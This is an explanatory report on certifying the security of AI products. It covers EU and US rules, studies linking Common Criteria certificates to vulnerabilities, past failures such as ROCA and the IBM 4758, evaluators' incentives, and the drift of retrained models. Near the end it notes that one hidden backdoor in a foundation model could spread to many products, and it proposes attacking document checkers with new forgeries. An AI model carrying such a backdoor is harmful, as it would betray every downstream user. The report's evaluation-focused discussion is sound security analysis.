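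High-risk AI products covered by both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act normally follow the AI Act's assessment procedure. But if the AI Act would allow self-assessment and the Cyber Resilience Act would require an outside assessor, the Cyber Resilience Act's procedure applies to the security requirements. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid an outside assessment by adding a high-risk AI function to an important product.

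An EUCC certificate can also support compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, but again only for the requirements it covers. ENISA has invited companies to join pilot evaluations that connect the two. A developer who expects to need both should write the security target with the Act's requirements in mind, because adding them later could mean another evaluation.

### New plans from the Commission

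In January 2026 the Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act, the law under which it created EUCC. One aim is to prepare new schemes within about twelve months, whereas EUCC took more than four years. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it can take effect.

Faster procedures wouldn't necessarily produce a scheme for AI. The Commission's published priorities for future certification are digital identity wallets, managed security services, industrial automation, secure development and cryptography.

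The Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI on 7 July 2026. According to eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning* (2026), the Commission wants more capacity to assess advanced models before they reach the EU market, and expects a third-party assessment capability to begin work in 2027. This capability will support the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

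Nothing in eWeek's account suggests that these assessors will certify anything. The plan is a policy roadmap and doesn't amend the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission hasn't specified which models the assessors will assess or which benchmarks they will use. Their findings could help the AI Office supervise model providers, and might help product developers if the Commission published them. But an assessment of a base model wouldn't cover the filters, tools and fine-tuning that a developer adds.

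Banks may feel pressure from their own supervisor sooner. On the same day, the European Central Bank told the large banks it supervises directly to submit plans on AI and cybersecurity by 31 October 2026. The plans must cover the banks' exposure to outside suppliers, so a certificate for the document checker could be useful evidence. eWeek doesn't list certification among the requirements, and a bank could reasonably submit test results instead.

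### The United States

The United States has no federal scheme specifically for certifying the security of AI products. Its Common Criteria scheme could certify a firewall that contains a trained model, but the laboratory would test what the firewall profile requires, which may be unrelated to the model. FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use, also accepts AI services, but its requirements concern general security controls such as access and monitoring.

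American rules on outside scrutiny of AI have mostly covered companies rather than products. Recent measures in Illinois and California deal with audits of developers or with the auditors themselves. An audit can establish that a developer followed its own safety procedures, and rules for auditors can make such findings more credible. But a bank could not use either to find out how often a particular version of a product accepts forged passports.

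Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, agreeing to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, has no legal force and does not create a product certificate.

An American bank that wanted a certified document checker would therefore have to require certification in its own contract. It could ask for an AIUC-1 certificate for the agent or a European certificate for the software, but it would still need to specify which attacks the checker must resist and how often it may fail.

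## Are certified products more secure?

A bank that buys only certified products has fewer to choose from and probably pays more for them. Whether it gets better security in return depends on the answers to three questions.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Does evaluation find flaws before release? | Laboratories' records of flaws that they found and developers fixed | Examples, but no counts |
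| Do certified products have fewer flaws afterwards? | Flaw rates for certified products and for similar uncertified ones that attackers study equally closely | Comparisons among certified products |
| Do buyers choose better? | Losses of buyers who relied on certificates and of buyers who didn't | Anecdotes, and a study of website seals |

Anderson's *Security Engineering* lists other evidence for judging a product, including breach reports and insurance claims. Insurance claims would be especially useful here because they record actual losses.

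### Flaws found before release

Evaluators do find real faults. Patel describes devices that accept an outdated protocol their developer claims they reject, or that trust a digital certificate the tester has broken. But the remedy he describes is often to amend the security target, the document that lists the product's security claims. If the developer only removes the claim that the device rejects the old protocol, the document becomes accurate but the device is no safer.

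He gives no figures for how often this happens, and the laboratories' records are confidential. Certification bodies could publish yearly totals of the flaws that evaluators found, with separate counts for those that developers fixed in the product and those they fixed by editing a document.

### What the vulnerability records show

The best evidence on the second question comes from *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and matched them with the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly known flaws under standardised product names. For each certificate, their program looked for a name with the same vendor, a matching version number and similar wording. Two of the researchers checked the results for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89 per cent of the matches were right.

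The program linked at least one vulnerability to 362 certificates (88 active and 274 archived), or about 7 per cent of the total. It found a matching product name for only 684 certificates, and the 362 are 53 per cent of those. Neither percentage is a fair flaw rate. The 7 per cent figure counts products missing from the database as flawless, and the 53 per cent figure is probably too high because products often enter the database only after somebody reports a flaw.

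About 41 per cent of the vulnerabilities were already public when the product received its certificate. The developer may have patched the certified version or left the affected function outside the evaluation boundary, so the evaluators didn't necessarily miss these vulnerabilities. Readers can seldom tell from the public documents what happened.

The researchers also tested whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (the number or severity of vulnerabilities always falls as the assurance level rises) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (it always rises with the level).

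| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Flaw-handling procedures | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Products with a higher EAL therefore tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but not noticeably fewer. Janovsky and colleagues call the severity relationships strong, which overstates them. Squaring the correlation of −0.28 gives 0.08, so the assurance level accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the severity rankings.

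The researchers tested only for negative correlations, so they report no finding for flaw-handling procedures, in the last row. But their figures suggest that a test for positive correlations would have found slightly more recorded vulnerabilities in products with stricter procedures. A likely explanation is that developers with good procedures report more of their flaws. If so, the number of recorded vulnerabilities partly reflects how openly developers report flaws.

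Several other things could produce the same correlations without certification making any difference:

- Developers who can afford a high assurance level may write better software anyway.
- Products at high levels may be smaller and simpler.
- Researchers look harder for flaws in popular products.
- The matching covers the whole product, including parts that the laboratory never examined.

The analysis also leaves out smart cards, because their makers rarely report flaws to the database. This is a serious gap, since smart cards account for 72 per cent of the active certificates at EAL4 or above (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, *Chain of trust*, 2024).

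The study has no matched group of uncertified products. The closest thing to one is a comparison with open-source projects, which have similar kinds of weakness, such as buffer overflows. That comparison covers the mix of flaws but not their number, so it can't show whether certified products have fewer.

They also read 25 maintenance updates for products with known vulnerabilities. One update fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified three years earlier. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the guidance to make sure customers kept it switched off.

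### Where the known failures lay

Critics of certification usually cite a few famous cases, which went wrong in different ways.

| Case | What went wrong | Relation to the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| ROCA, 2017 | A library on Infineon chips made weak encryption keys | Missed inside the scope; the attack was new |
| TPM-Fail | The time that a security chip took to sign data revealed its secret key | Probably missed inside the scope, since signing is a main function of such a chip |
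| Minerva | A smart card leaked its key in a similar way | Outside the protection claimed for a component; missed in the finished card |
| Ingenico i3300 PIN-entry device | A hole and a paperclip gave access to customers' PINs | Missed inside the scope, and never certified |
| IBM 4758 encryption device | Its software let an attacker extract the keys | Outside the scope |

All of these flaws were present at the evaluation rather than introduced by a later update. The ROCA weakness was in the library when the laboratory examined it, but the method of exploiting it came later. Infineon's chip certificates name the affected library version, so the library was in scope. The flaw also spread to other products. In the 2024 study, Janovsky and colleagues found 77 certified products that relied, directly or through another component, on one of the affected chips.

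Minerva shows how a certified part can lead to an insecure product. The card used an encryption toolbox with its own certificate. The toolbox's security target described secure functions and faster ones without the same protection, and the card's developer probably used the faster ones by mistake.

Patel is wrong to call the PIN-entry device certified. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) explains that a licensed laboratory evaluated it for the British banking industry, but no certification body took part. Electronic Payments International's *Researchers at the University of Cambridge’s Computer Laboratory* reports that GCHQ, the agency then responsible for Common Criteria in Britain, hadn't heard of the evaluation.

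The failure is still embarrassing for the laboratory. The protection profile required that attaching a PIN-tapping device cost an attacker at least $25,000 per terminal. But the communication line carried PINs unencrypted, and the terminal had a rear compartment where a criminal could hide the equipment.

An IBM encryption device had the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for such equipment. Its evaluators examined the tamper-proof hardware but not the banking software that ran on it. That software let users combine two short keys, each weak enough to guess, into one long key that the device trusted. An attacker could then export the bank's other keys, encrypted with the long key, and decrypt them.

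### Do buyers choose better?

*Certification and Evaluation*, by Anderson and Fuloria, reports that most of IBM's customers didn't know the certificate covered only the hardware. It also describes how Oracle advertised certified products as "unbreakable" and researchers soon found vulnerabilities in them. Oracle's senior staff still considered the campaign a great success for sales. These anecdotes suggest that certificates influence buyers, but not that they lead buyers to choose more secure products.

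Many buyers have little choice because governments require certification for certain purchases. Demand was once weak among buyers who were free to choose. Nextgov's *Facing the bottom line* (2003) reported that American civilian agencies showed no sign of adopting the Common Criteria, and that defence and intelligence buyers alone were too small a market to justify the cost.

A certificate helps buyers only if good products can earn it more easily than bad ones. When bad products are more likely to be certified, economists call the result adverse selection. Moore's *Economics* cites Ben Edelman's study of TRUSTe, a seal for trustworthy websites. Edelman classified 5.4 per cent of the sites with the seal as "bad" because they distributed spam or malicious software, compared with 2.5 per cent of all sites. Dishonest sites could apparently get the seal more easily than they could reform.

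A Common Criteria certificate is much harder to get, so the figures don't apply to it. But the same problem arises whenever the applicant can choose an easy test. For instance, a worse product could have met the pass marks for MindSpore just as easily.

### The laboratory's customer is the developer

Murdoch and colleagues trace the problem to a change in who hires the evaluator. In 1970, a US government report recommended that experts inspect a computer system on behalf of the official responsible for running it. The US National Security Agency later did these inspections itself. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor hires the laboratory and can shop for a lenient one. Some laboratories with high standards have complained of losing business.

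Anderson and Fuloria report that under the old arrangement, government evaluations often took two to three years, so certified products lagged well behind the market. Paying commercial laboratories instead was meant to get more products evaluated and reduce the cost.

Defenders of the present system have four main replies.

**Accreditation.** A laboratory that does poor work can lose its licence, but this threat works only if it is enforced. In 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost one. The lack of revocations could also mean that the laboratories were competent, but Anderson and Fuloria had pointed out in 2009 that laboratories kept their licences however many flaws later emerged in products they had evaluated.

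**Review by the certification body.** This is a better answer because the laboratory doesn't make the final decision. The PIN-entry device was evaluated without this review, and the evaluation missed a serious flaw. But one case can't show that a review would have caught it, and the chips affected by ROCA had full certificates. Reviewers can also have conflicts of interest. In the 1990s, French officials wanted a European standard for tachographs that suited French suppliers, and had an English laboratory evaluate the protection profile for it. The British government thought the design was insecure but did not object, because doing so would have undermined confidence in its own laboratories.

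Shared protection profiles hold every product in a category to the same requirements and tests, so a developer gains less by shopping for a lenient laboratory. This works well for prescribed tests but less well for the search for unknown weaknesses, which still depends on the evaluator's skill and the time available. Suppliers may also influence the profile. Anderson and Fuloria argue that vendors in effect wrote the American standards for high-security locks, which tested resistance to picking but not to "bumping", a simple technique that opens most such locks.

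People who lose money when a product fails have a reason to demand good tests. Anderson and Fuloria are most optimistic about industrial control systems, because the companies that buy them bear the losses from sabotage and know a lot about the equipment. The oil company Shell, for example, agreed to push for a private security certificate in its purchasing requirements.

Liability can also fall on the wrong people. Banks have used certificates to argue that customers must have been careless with their PINs, which gives the banks less reason to improve security. Hardly anybody bought certified electronic-signature devices when European law made their owners liable for any signature that appeared to come from them.

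Liability seems the strongest reply if the buyer bears the loss and chooses the laboratory. A bank that loses money on forged passports would have a good reason to hire strict testers. If the bank can pass its losses on to customers, this reply fails too.

The incentive argument is persuasive, but it rests on reasoning and individual cases. Nobody in this debate has shown that products evaluated by lenient laboratories have more flaws. Researchers could look for a difference using the sec-certs database, which lists the evaluating laboratory for many products, but they would have to account for the different kinds of product each laboratory handles.

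### Nine ways for an evaluation to fail

Patel focuses more on what goes wrong during the work than on who pays. He sorts the failures into nine classes, roughly in the order they occur. The examples in the last column apply his classes to the document checker and are not his.

| Class | Failure | Possible example for the document checker |
|---|---|---|
| E1. Scope | The boundary is too broad, too narrow or full of delegated functions | The model is outside the boundary |
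| E2. Profile conformance | The product lacks something that its protection profile demands | The profile requires stored logs, and the checker keeps none |
| E3. Requirement coverage | The product doesn't do what the security target claims | The claims describe last year's weights |
| E4. Evidence | The records don't support the verdict | The testers can't show why the checker rejected a forgery |
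| E5. Cryptography | Exact claims depend on parts that another company made | The developer can't explain how a chip generates random numbers |
| E6. Test coverage | Testers examine easy functions more thoroughly than hard ones | They try hundreds of image files but few printed passports |
| E7. Vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a limited search for a determined attack | Nobody on the team has attacked a trained model before |
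| E8. Guidance | Customers can't reach or keep the evaluated configuration | A restart restores the old acceptance score |
| E9. Drift | The product and its settings change after certification | The company retrains the model every month |

Patel argues that developers can prevent seven of these classes by preparing better. They can only reduce E7 and E9, which come from the evaluation model, because a laboratory has to stop searching at some point and a certificate applies to a fixed version.

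Two problems with certification affect AI products most. The first is that the search for flaws has no natural limit because, as Patel points out, the characteristic failures of a learned component emerge through discovery and can't be specified in advance. The second is that products drift from the version that was certified. Retraining speeds up this drift, although early research has begun to address how to keep certificates up to date.

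The taxonomy comes from one evaluator at one laboratory, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a measure of how common each failure is. The classes that matter most for AI are among those where Patel has the least direct experience. He relies on public documents for five classes, including E7 and E9, and says vulnerability analysis is the class furthest from his hands-on work.

### Cost, time and monthly releases

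The usual figures for an evaluation, hundreds of thousands of dollars and months to years, rest on less evidence than their frequent repetition suggests. Patel takes his figures from the 2023 sec-certs study, which cites earlier publications. The 2024 study gives a similar amount in euros for most certified products. None of the three sources breaks the cost down by assurance level or separates the laboratory's fee from the cost of the developer's own work.

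Fully evaluating every monthly release would be impractical even if each evaluation took only six months and cost only $200,000. A developer who submitted every release would have six evaluations under way at any time and spend $2.4 million a year. Each certificate would arrive after the developer had released six newer versions. Reusing evidence could reduce the cost considerably, but evaluations would have to take less than a month for customers to be able to buy the current version with a certificate that covers it.

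Anderson and Fuloria made the same objection about operating systems with monthly security patches, so the problem predates AI. They proposed examining how a vendor receives reports of flaws, tests new releases and helps customers install them. For a trained model, testing new releases would have to include attacking them.

High fixed costs also favour large companies. A small developer with an excellent document checker may have no certificate because it can't afford the $200,000, so a bank that considers only certified products would never see the checker.

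### What carries over to AI products

The incentive argument applies almost unchanged to AI products, because it concerns who chooses and pays the laboratory. It may be even stronger for AI products, because the developer has more freedom to set an easy test when there is no shared profile.

The lessons about components also apply to AI products. One foundation model can be built into hundreds of products, much as Infineon's library was built into many smart cards, so a single hidden backdoor could affect them all. In a close parallel to Minerva, a developer might rely on a certified base model for something its evaluation never covered.

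The correlations between assurance levels and vulnerabilities come from conventional products such as operating systems and network equipment, so they are a poor guide to the security of AI products. They might predict the security of the document checker's login screen, but there is no reason to expect them to predict how often its model accepts a forgery.

Vulnerability databases may not record ways of fooling a particular model, so a future study using the same matching method could find very few vulnerabilities in certified AI products and make them look safer than they are. There are also too few certificates to study. Even if two certified products had no serious flaws, the share of such products with serious flaws could still be as high as 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. MindSpore's two certificates provide even less evidence, because they cover versions of the same framework.

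Researchers could test products like the document checker themselves instead of waiting for public reports. They could buy several certified and uncertified checkers, attack each with new forgeries on the same budget, and compare the success rates. Each developer's skill would still affect the results, so the fairest comparison would include versions of the same products from before and after their first evaluation.
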